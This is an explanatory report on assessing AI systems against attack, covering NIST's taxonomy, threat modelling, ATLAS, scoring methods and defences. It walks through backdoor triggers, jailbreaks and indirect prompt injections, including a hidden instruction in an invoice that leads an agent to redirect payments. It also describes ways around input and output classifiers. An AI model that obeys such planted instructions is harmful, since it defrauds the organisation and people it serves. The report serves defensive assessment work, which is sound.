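# Assessing AI systems for resilience against attack through people, policy, process and technology

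## What is being assessed, and the attacks it must withstand

Assessing an AI system for resilience means finding out whether it can keep working as intended while an adversary tries to make it misbehave, leak information or fail. The adversary may be a fraudster, a rival firm, a hostile army or an employee with a grievance. Organisations defend themselves with controls, also called mitigations, which are measures that make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Some controls are software, but others are rules, working routines or decisions about whom to trust, and an assessor has to examine all of them.

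Assessing AI systems for resilience against attack draws on computer security, whose practitioners have tested networks and programs for decades, and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary technical standards. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify the known attacks and defences and report that more than 11,000 papers in the field were posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

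### Models, systems and resilience

A model is a large set of numbers, fitted to data during training, that turns an input into an output. An image classifier turns a picture into a label, and a language model turns text into more text. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, equipment, people and rules through which an organisation uses it.

An insurance company might use an AI assistant to handle incoming mail. The system includes the language model, the program that feeds it letters, the customer database it can search, the account from which it can send replies, the clerk who reviews its drafts, and the rule that no payment goes out without the clerk's approval. An adversary can attack any of these, so the system could still leak the customer database even if the model passed every laboratory test.

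Official usage is at least this broad. Vassilev and colleagues count the data, the model, the processes of training, testing and deployment, and the surrounding software as components, and they allow "system" to include the organisation and society around the technology. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, is just as broad. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft does not define AI, and its "AI systems" include whole organisations that incorporate AI. Nobody can test a whole organisation at once, so an assessor has to choose a narrower scope and be able to justify it.

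Robustness, security and resilience are often confused. Robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are altered, by chance or on purpose. Security is broader and means keeping adversaries from reaching, altering or misusing the system. Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack, detect it, keep essential functions running and recover.

NIST itself does not separate these terms very strictly. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" for withstanding attacks on security and privacy in general, and when Vassilev lists the attributes of trustworthy AI from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, "secure and resilient" is a single entry. The narrower sense of robustness is more useful to an assessor, who can test it directly by altering the inputs and counting the wrong outputs.

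A system can be resilient even when its model is not robust. Suppose a car's vision model misreads a defaced speed sign. The system is still resilient if the car's software compares the reading with the limit on its map, keeps to the lower of the two and reports the sign to the manufacturer. A model that reads 99 out of 100 defaced signs correctly is more robust, but the system it belongs to is fragile if nobody would find out about the sign it misread.

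### The main classes of attack

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The standard example is a road sign with a few black and white stickers, which a driver still reads correctly but a classifier assigns to another class. Researchers treat finding such a change as an optimisation problem, in which they look for the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the model assign a wrong label t to x + δ. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the picture accordingly. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the outputs has to search by trial and error, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

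Real evaders have often used cruder methods than that. In the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, including some that used masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. Federal prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, in a fraud scheme worth 2.5 million dollars. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an examination of 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. It found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector outright, because the detector didn't mark those as uncertain. An assessor who tries only mathematically refined attacks will therefore miss some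 of the most likely ones.

Poisoning is tampering with training data, or with the model itself, before use. Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails intended to mislead it as it learned. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations with users, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours. Both systems kept learning from material that strangers supplied. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. They also cite work showing that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on, so the difficulty depends heavily on where the data comes from.

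A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the chosen class, and then put any picture with the patch into that class. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. Poisoning that degrades a whole model usually lowers its accuracy, but a backdoor is harder for an assessor to detect because the model can still score well on ordinary test data, which does not contain the trigger.

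In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in material that a language model processes, so that the model follows them instead of the operator's. The attacker can type these instructions into the chat (direct injection) or put them in a document, web page or email (indirect injection). At the insurance company, a claim letter could contain an instruction, in white text on white paper, for the assistant to include other customers' details in its reply. A clerk could then trigger the attack with an ordinary request to summarise the letter. The attack is possible because the operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the letter all reach the model as text, and nothing in the model reliably enforces which of them has authority.

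A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word, then answered when the same word appeared as a picture made of typed characters. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can look alike, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection. A vendor's claim that its product "resists prompt injection" is of little use until the vendor explains which of these attacks it tested.

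Finally, attackers can steal the model or the data behind it. In model extraction, the attacker sends a service many queries and uses the answers to build a model that performs much like the original. Researchers have done this to several commercial services. Extraction also helps with other attacks, because an attacker with a good copy can take their time preparing evasions on it. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model tends to make smaller errors on examples it trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was there. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

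### NIST's taxonomy and its draft successor

In a March 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. An attacker may aim to deny others the use of the system (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or extract confidential information (privacy). For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the restrictions on what the system will do. Attacks range from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little and can perhaps only submit queries.

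| Attack | What the adversary needs | Goal in the NIST taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Control of an input | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Some of the training data, or the model itself | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Some of the training data or code, and a later input | Integrity; in generative AI also privacy |
| Direct prompt injection | Access to the prompt | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse |
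| Indirect prompt injection | Control of a document, page or message that the model processes | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Jailbreak | Access to the prompt | Misuse, filed under prompt injection |
| Model extraction, membership inference | Ability to send queries | Privacy |

Each class also has an identifier (evasion is NISTAML.022), which lets two assessors check that they tested the same thing. Anyone who relies on the identifiers should check NIST's corrections, because the agency announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on the page where the index of Vassilev and colleagues' report begins.

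NIST's taxonomy does not cover everything that can go wrong. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model to ordinary cybersecurity. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI) and the top-ten lists of the software-security group OWASP each cover only part of the field. Cisco's framework also includes harmful content and collusion between AI agents. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in promoting its framework, but its criticism of NIST's taxonomy is fair, since Vassilev and colleagues limit the scope themselves.

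On 9 November 2026 NIST published SP 2400-102, a draft successor to the March 2025 report with the same title (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), and it is taking comments until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, in which a language model has tools for taking actions such as browsing the web or running commands, and announces a separate index of such attacks. That would fill an obvious gap, because the March 2025 report has less than a page on the security of agents. The basis of classification appears to be unchanged, since the abstract lists the same dimensions in nearly the same words.

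The draft refers to "SI systems", for "super intelligence", where the earlier report had "AI systems". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the term to an executive order of September 2026 that prescribes it for federal agencies. The change could mislead newcomers, because the new term does not indicate how capable a system is.

### Why ordinary IT security is not enough

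Ordinary IT security (software updates, passwords, encryption, network monitoring) remains necessary, because an adversary who takes over the server does not need stickers or hidden text. It is insufficient because an adversary can manipulate a model through the data it processes, without any flaw in the software. The poisoned claim letter at the insurance company arrives through the proper channel, carries no virus and exploits no programming error, and the assistant then uses permissions it legitimately holds. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gathers the views of more than 400 participants who met in May 2026 to discuss such incidents, along with misuse and malfunction. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop identified that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection.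 Disconnecting one machine may not stop a compromised agent if the agent can reach several other services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions.

A second difference from older branches of security is the lack of proofs. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences simply because they appear to work. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security. A good test result therefore holds for the attacks the assessor tried, on the version the assessor had,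 and it becomes less informative as attackers learn.

### Four kinds of control

Controls fall into four groups according to what they act on. Controls on people determine whom an organisation trusts and what those people can do. The insurance company might vet the engineers who can change the assistant's instructions, and train its clerks to recognise a suspicious draft. Policy sets what is allowed and who decides, such as whether the assistant may handle medical claims at all and who can switch it off. It includes the company's legal duties as well as its own rules. Process is the way people do the work and check it, such as testing each new version of the model before release or reviewing a sample of replies every week. Technology covers the controls that the machine enforces even when nobody is paying attention. If the assistant's account has no permission to open the payroll database,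 the assistant cannot open it, whatever instructions a letter contains.

These boundaries are conventional. A rule that a clerk must approve every payment is a process control, but it is also a technical one if the payment software blocks each payment until the clerk confirms it. It is more useful for an assessor to ask what would have to go wrong for a fraudulent payment to get through than to argue over the label. The cause might be a bug in the software or a clerk who approves two hundred requests a day without reading them. It also matters to count the approval only once. An organisation that lists it under both process and technology will appear to have two layers of defence where it has one, and any estimate of its layers' combined protection will be too high.

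## Setting the scope: adversaries, attack paths and the controls on each

The first half of an assessment is desk work, done before anyone attacks the system. The assessor lists what the organisation could lose, diagrams the system, describes the likely adversaries and the routes they could take, and lists the existing controls on each route. This produces a threat model (who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach) and a list of gaps in the controls.

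To illustrate the steps, suppose a wholesaler buys from 400 suppliers and receives their invoices by email as PDF files. Its AI agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and updates the supplier's payment record if the invoice gives a new address or bank account. Every Friday, payment software pays each supplier the amount due, using the bank account in its record. A fraudster plans to redirect a real supplier's money to his own account by hiding text in an invoice.

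### Assets and harm

The wholesaler's money is the obvious asset, but its payment records, negotiated prices and ability to pay on time also matter. Published checklists help identify the less obvious assets. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts assets into five layers: data, software, storage, computing hardware and network. *Making Sense of Security for AI* (Zeltser) lists eight classes of asset that need AI-specific defences, including an agent's identity, meaning the accounts, keys and permissions it uses to act. The agent's account in the payment software may be the wholesaler's most dangerous asset, and a team that listed only models and data would miss it.

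The assessor and the organisation then agree on what counts as harm, in terms that somebody can check afterwards. Without that agreement, people can argue after every test about whether the attack succeeded. "A payment goes to an account the supplier does not own" is precise enough. "The agent is manipulated" is too vague, because it would include an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to write in capitals, which harms nobody. The wholesaler might add that no supplier may learn another's prices and that payments may not stop for more than two working days.

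### Where outside data enters

Next, the assessor draws a diagram of the system, tracing the data from its arrival to the action it leads to. At the wholesaler, an invoice goes from the mailbox to a program that extracts the text, then to the language model, which can read the purchase orders and change the payment records. A clerk approves the Friday payments.

The assessor marks every point on the drawing where outside material comes in. The mailbox is an obvious one, but it is easier to miss updates from the model's vendor, the open-source library that extracts the text, and the comments suppliers type into an order form. The agent's own notes belong on the drawing too. If the agent saves a remark in a supplier's record and reads it again next month, an instruction from a hostile invoice can reach the agent again long after someone has deleted the email.

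It also helps to draw what the clerk and the model each see. A clerk who opens the PDF sees a printed page, but the extraction program passes all the text in the file to the model, including hidden text. The clerk therefore can't catch the hidden instruction by looking at the page.

### Who might attack

The assessor records each adversary's goal, knowledge and access. The fraudster wants money. He knows from the vendor's website that the wholesaler uses an agent, but he has never seen its instructions. He can send emails, and he learns whether an attack worked only when the money arrives. A dishonest supplier also knows real order numbers, and she receives replies that help her adjust her next attempt. An accounts clerk may know the exact wording of the agent's instructions and which payments get a second check.

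These people face different controls, so one assessment of "the attacker" would be misleading. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) has system owners fill in a separate questionnaire for each adversary. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) instead defines three positions an attacker may hold: someone who can influence the software and models the organisation obtains from outside, someone who can send requests to the system's interface, and an insider with authorised access to data. The fraudster fits none of these positions neatly, because he emails a document that the wholesaler's own system feeds to the model, without tampering with any software or calling the agent's interface. An assessor who starts from a standard list should therefore check it against the drawing.

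Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker who has reached a position can try as often as he likes. This is sensible for the wholesaler too, since sending another invoice costs almost nothing.

### The attack path and its controls

An attack path is the sequence of steps an adversary takes from their starting position to the harm. The table shows the fraudster's path through the fictional wholesaler and the existing controls on each step.

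| Step | People | Policy | Process | Technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text from a supplier's hacked mailbox | Clerks can recognise fake invoices, but don't open those the agent handles | Only registered addresses may send invoices | Gap | The mail server rejects forged sender addresses |
| 2. The hidden text reaches the model | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
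| 3. The model obeys it and requests a new bank account for the supplier | Gap | Gap | The vendor tested the agent once, before launch | The agent's instructions tell it to ignore commands in invoices |
| 4. The payment software changes the record | Gap | Staff must phone the supplier before any change of bank account | Staff phone about changes they make themselves, but not about the agent's | Gap: the agent's account can edit every record |
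| 5. The Friday run pays the fraudster | A clerk approves a list of names and amounts | Payments above 10,000 euros need a second approval | Gap | Gap |
| 6. The theft goes unnoticed | The supplier eventually complains | Gap | Staff compare supplier statements with payments each month | The software logs every change, but nobody reads the log |

Half of the 24 cells are filled, yet the fraudster can still complete the attack. The controls on step 1 fail because the email comes from a hacked mailbox, so its address is genuine. The clerk in step 5 approves a list that omits account numbers, and a second person checking the same list would notice no more than the clerk does. The phone call appears under both policy and process but counts as one control.

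The wholesaler does not need to fill every empty cell. Step 4 deserves attention first, because any fraud that redirects an existing supplier's payments by altering the record has to pass through it, whether the instruction came from an invoice, an order form or a bribed clerk. A different harm needs its own table. For example, an attacker could use hidden text to instruct the agent to copy other suppliers' prices into a reply, which does not involve a bank account.

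### MITRE ATLAS as a source of attack paths

An assessor working from imagination alone will miss some attack paths. The ATLAS catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, can suggest others. Its entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The catalogue lists "tactics", the aims an adversary has at each stage, such as stealing data, and "techniques", the ways of achieving them. It also contains mitigations for particular techniques, and case studies showing how attackers combined techniques in one attack. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, and intends people to use the two together.

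ATLAS is growing quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. EC-Council, a training company, later counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly and has expanded its coverage of language models and agents. An assessor should record which release they used, because later releases may include attack paths that it lacks.

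One of the agent techniques closely matches the wholesaler's price leak. Zenity, a security company that contributed to the catalogue, describes attackers who prompt an agent to call a tool that can write, such as one that sends email or updates customer records, and hide the stolen data in what the tool writes. To the security team, this may look like the agent's ordinary work.

MITRE (2026) used ATLAS in this way to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The MITRE team matched the attacks to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed how each technique led to the next, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. In the wholesaler's case, changing the bank account is such a chokepoint.

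ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label, which ranks the techniques only roughly. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An assessor can use the labels to put established attacks ahead of emerging ones, but a technique with no known victims may still be easy to carry out. The case studies need similar care, because CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes them as real attacks on real systems, while MITRE says its evidence includes demonstrations.

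The ATLAS catalogue is also incomplete. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the research literature. They reported several that ATLAS lacked, including the theft of models from commercial language-model services. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract attack details from more than 300 articles, and ATLAS has grown since, so anyone using their list should check it against the current release.

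### How FRAME scores attacks

FRAME is a method for ranking attacks on machine-learning systems, meant for owners who know their system well but are not experts in attacking it. Its questionnaire covers the system, what the chosen adversary can do to it, and how bad each kind of harm would be. FRAME converts the answers about the adversary and the harm into numbers between 0 and 1. Shapira and colleagues also prepared a map that links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it causes.

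The score combines three quantities:

- Feasibility (F) starts as the product of the scores for all the conditions the attack needs, so one missing condition makes the product zero. FRAME then takes the logarithm and rescales it, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
- The success rate (R) comes from published experiments on similar systems. If there is no exact match, FRAME uses looser matches and gives them less weight.
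- Impact (I) reflects how many harms the attack causes and how severe they are.

FRAME calculates the likelihood of an attack as L = F × R, where F is its feasibility and R is its success rate. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks, then combines the two results as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical). The final score is ten times this combined likelihood times the impact, with a maximum of 10. For example, an attack that only works digitally, with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.5 and an impact of 0.9, has a likelihood of 0.4 and a score of 3.6.

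FRAME's impact formula needs checking before anyone implements it. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but their printed formula multiplies (1 − severity) across the harms, and that product falls as harms are added or become more severe. One harm of severity 0.5 gives 0.5, while two give 0.25. They presumably meant to subtract the product from 1, which gives 0.75 for two harms and matches their description.

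Rescaling feasibility gives the most feasible attack a 1 even if every attack on the system is difficult. The scores therefore rank the attacks on one system but don't show whether that system is safe, and a score of 6 may mean different things at different companies.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. The systems scored customer reviews, classified malware in email, steered traffic in a mobile network, ranked image quality, directed satellite beams and rated the relevance of products. For the review system, the adversary was someone posing as a buyer. The top attack, which scored 5.984, was to submit variations of a review and watch where the site placed them. An attack that slowed the system scored 2.849.

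The developers and researchers who worked with each of the six systems consistently agreed with FRAME's five highest-ranked attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the experts were shown FRAME's output, and agreeing with a plausible list is much easier than producing the same one independently. The evaluation also included no attacks on the six systems, so it can't show whether the highest-ranked attacks were the most likely to work.

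The wholesaler would also have a problem because none of the six systems was a language-model agent that takes actions. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications behind FRAME's success rates, so an estimate for an agent reading invoices would probably rest on studies of systems only loosely similar to it. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the records from papers, and when they checked 50 by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

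They also show how to update a score after the owner adds a defence, but their method overstates the defence's effect. If retraining on examples of attacks brings the success rate down to 30%, they multiply the old score by 0.3, which takes the top attack on the review system from 5.984 to 1.795. The old score already includes the old success rate, however. If that rate was 60%, a fall to 30% halves the risk, whereas their calculation cuts it by 70%.

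### Judging feasibility from evidence of controls

Huang and colleagues start from the controls instead. Their assessor inspects configuration files, lists of software components, logs and similar evidence, and scores each of 62 controls from 0 to 3. For limits on how many requests a user can send, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to circumstances.

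A mapping written by people then connects these controls to the mitigations in ATLAS. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, while others can stand in for one another. The strength of the mitigation is the score of its weakest mandatory control or of its best substitute, whichever is lower. For each attack technique, the mapping also marks some mitigations as core, because they block something the attack depends on, and the others as optional. Fixed rules turn the strengths into a feasibility level:

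| Feasibility of the technique | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation is at 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation is at 0, but one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | All core mitigations are at 2 or 3 and no optional one is at 0, but a core one is at 2 or an optional one is at 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | All core mitigations are at 3 and all optional ones are at 2 or 3 |

Suppose the wholesaler's assessor treats limits on the agent's permissions as the only core mitigation for step 4, and logging as optional. The agent can edit every record, so the core mitigation scores 0 and feasibility is 3, however good the logs are. If the payment software held each change until an employee confirmed it, the assessor might raise the core mitigation's score to 2. With logging at 1, feasibility would then fall to 1.

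Huang and colleagues insist that these levels are not probabilities. A 3 means that the controls in evidence leave the technique achievable, regardless of how often anyone will try it. The numbers only express an order, so a 3 does not mean "three times as likely as a 1". Avoiding probabilities is sensible, since organisations rarely have the incident data to estimate them.

The trial covered five open-source projects, including KServe and vLLM, which organisations use to run models. Only 15 of the 62 controls left evidence that an outsider could expect to find in a public code repository, and Huang and colleagues used these to assess 54 techniques. They scored missing evidence as 0. KServe had 19 techniques at the highest level, and a small demonstration project had all 54 there. When they recalculated the results as if up to eight controls per project were at full strength, nine techniques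 in each project were at the lowest level, but every project still had some at the highest. They then added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM, and exactly one technique in each copy dropped a level.

They also verified by computer that the rules are consistent, for example that strengthening a control never raises feasibility. This helps an auditor, who can trace a result back to a file. But the trial included no attacks, so nobody yet knows whether level 3 techniques are easier to carry out in practice than level 1 techniques. The trial also did not test ranking by harm, because every technique had the same impact score.

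### Ratings are judgements, and a filled cell may be worthless

Even with written criteria and the same files, two assessors can disagree. When a second assessor rescored two of the projects for Huang and colleagues, 18 of the 30 control scores matched the first assessor's, and 11 of the other 12 differed by one level. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That seems optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements only one assessor gave a 0, which means they disagreed about whether the control existed. Under the rules, a single core mitigation at 0 puts a technique at the highest level. The disagreements were concentrated among controls that a document described but no file showed in operation.

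The mapping is also a judgement. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques in all five projects went to the highest level and stayed there after the improvements. Giving everything the worst rating doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, labels his ratings of how well countermeasures protect agents as expert judgement and states that no value in the book is a measurement. Other assessors would do well to label their ratings the same way.

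Threat-and-control tables have a simpler weakness, which is that they can show that a control exists without showing how well it works. Zeltser's AI Defense Matrix sets his eight classes of asset against the six functions in NIST's cybersecurity framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which makes 48 cells. For each cell, the user asks whether the organisation has any process or technology there, and records the gaps. This can quickly reveal that, for example, nobody is responsible for recovering from a compromised agent. But in the cell for protecting the data its agent reads, the wholesaler could enter the instruction that tells the agent to ignore commands in invoices, even though that instruction may stop very few attacks.

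An assessor can reduce the problem by writing the evidence for each control into its cell. A written rule is the weakest evidence. A software setting is better, a record of the control operating is better still, and a test in which the control stopped an attack is best. For the wholesaler's phone-call rule, the assessor could ask for the last ten changes of bank account and the note of each call. If the agent made six of those changes and nobody phoned about any of the six, the assessor should write "gap" in the cell.

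## Technical controls and where they fail

The hidden text in the fraudster's invoice passes through several programs before any money moves, and the wholesaler could put a control at each one. An image classifier has fewer places for controls because it takes in a picture and outputs a label, so most of its protection has to come from how developers train it or combine its answers.

### Adversarial training

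In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on pictures that the training program has already attacked. They look for the model settings θ that solve

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the picture and ε the largest change allowed. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses θ to make that maximum as small as possible. The training program approximates the maximum by changing each picture slightly, several times, in the direction that raises the loss. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. This takes several times as much computing as ordinary training, but the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained the usual way.

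RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table gives the averages for the tests that limit how much each colour value can change. An ε of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

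| Test pictures and ε | Models | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack | Accuracy given up on unaltered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

These averages include old and weak models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the figures are 75.2% and 42.7%. The last column is rough because about half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related design rather than an exact match. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, but this is based on just ten models.

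So even the best model misclassifies a quarter of the attacked pictures in a test with ten classes. The protection also covers only changes within ε. A sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels by far more than 8 levels, and training against faint changes across the whole image gives no particular protection from it. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to the type of attack used in training. Leaderboard scores are best read as upper limits, since a stronger attack can lower them. For example, the second-ranked CIFAR-100 model scored 44.8% against AutoAttack but 42.3% against a stronger attack.

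### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a single answer with a vote. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most frequent label. Unlike adversarial training, this comes with a mathematical guarantee. The winning label cannot change as long as the attacker's change stays within a certified radius R, which *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, gives as

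R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

pA is a cautiously low estimate of the share of copies that get the winning label, and pB is a cautiously high estimate of the share that get the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

That radius is small. It limits the square root of the summed squares of all changes to the picture's colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who spreads the change evenly over them can move each by about 3 of 255 levels. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the radius. More noise would increase the radius for the same votes, but it would also obscure the picture and make the votes less clear.

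The vote also takes a lot of computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per picture, plus an initial 100, and accepted a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate. A classifier that needs 5 milliseconds per picture would take about 50 seconds to process the copies one by one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports producing certificates almost ten times faster.

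It also lists results for older methods, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes. One of them certifies the correct label for 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and for 29.2% at a radius of 3. Without noise in the training data, the same method certifies 10.2% at a radius of 0.5, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

The guarantee covers values added to or subtracted from the pixels. Rotating a picture, cropping it or adding a sticker usually falls far outside the guarantee, so the system needs another check for those changes, such as a second sensor. The radius also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and a smoothed classifier's label can be just as stable when it is wrong.

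### Input and output classifiers

Developers of language models often use smaller models to check the main model's inputs and outputs. An input classifier scores each request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still producing it and can cut it off.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built such a pair of classifiers for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, generated artificial examples of each kind and trained both classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, they can amend the list and retrain the classifiers.

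*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways past this pair. Attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, or got the model to answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

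The researchers responded by scoring each answer together with its question, which increased the compute needed for the check by about 50%. They offset this increase by using two stages, in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then decides using a weighted average of both scores.

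| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found by red teams | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Question and answer scored together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak had to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The gain in security is less certain than the clear savings in computing. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. With much effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks that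 worked across the questions on the two-stage system without the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, contrast their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate of the version published in 2025. But in their own comparison of the systems, the older design's rate is only 0.073%, and the final system refuses more often than the two systems before it.

The wholesaler needs a filter that detects prompt injection rather than requests about weapons, because its fraudster wants to change a bank account. PIGuard is one such classifier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to score each sentence of outside text and delete the suspicious ones before the agent saw them. The agents did simulated banking, travel and office-chat tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed injections, but 28.0% succeeded once an attacking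 program could reword its injections after seeing which ones worked.

In one of their cases, which could have happened at the wholesaler, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker has added text to the bill. The fixed injection addressed the agent directly, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The reworded one looked like ordinary payment details, so PIGuard deleted nothing and the agent paid the attacker. It is hard to see how any text filter could reliably catch this, because a genuine notice of a new bank account and a fraudulent one can be identical word for word and differ only in who wrote them.

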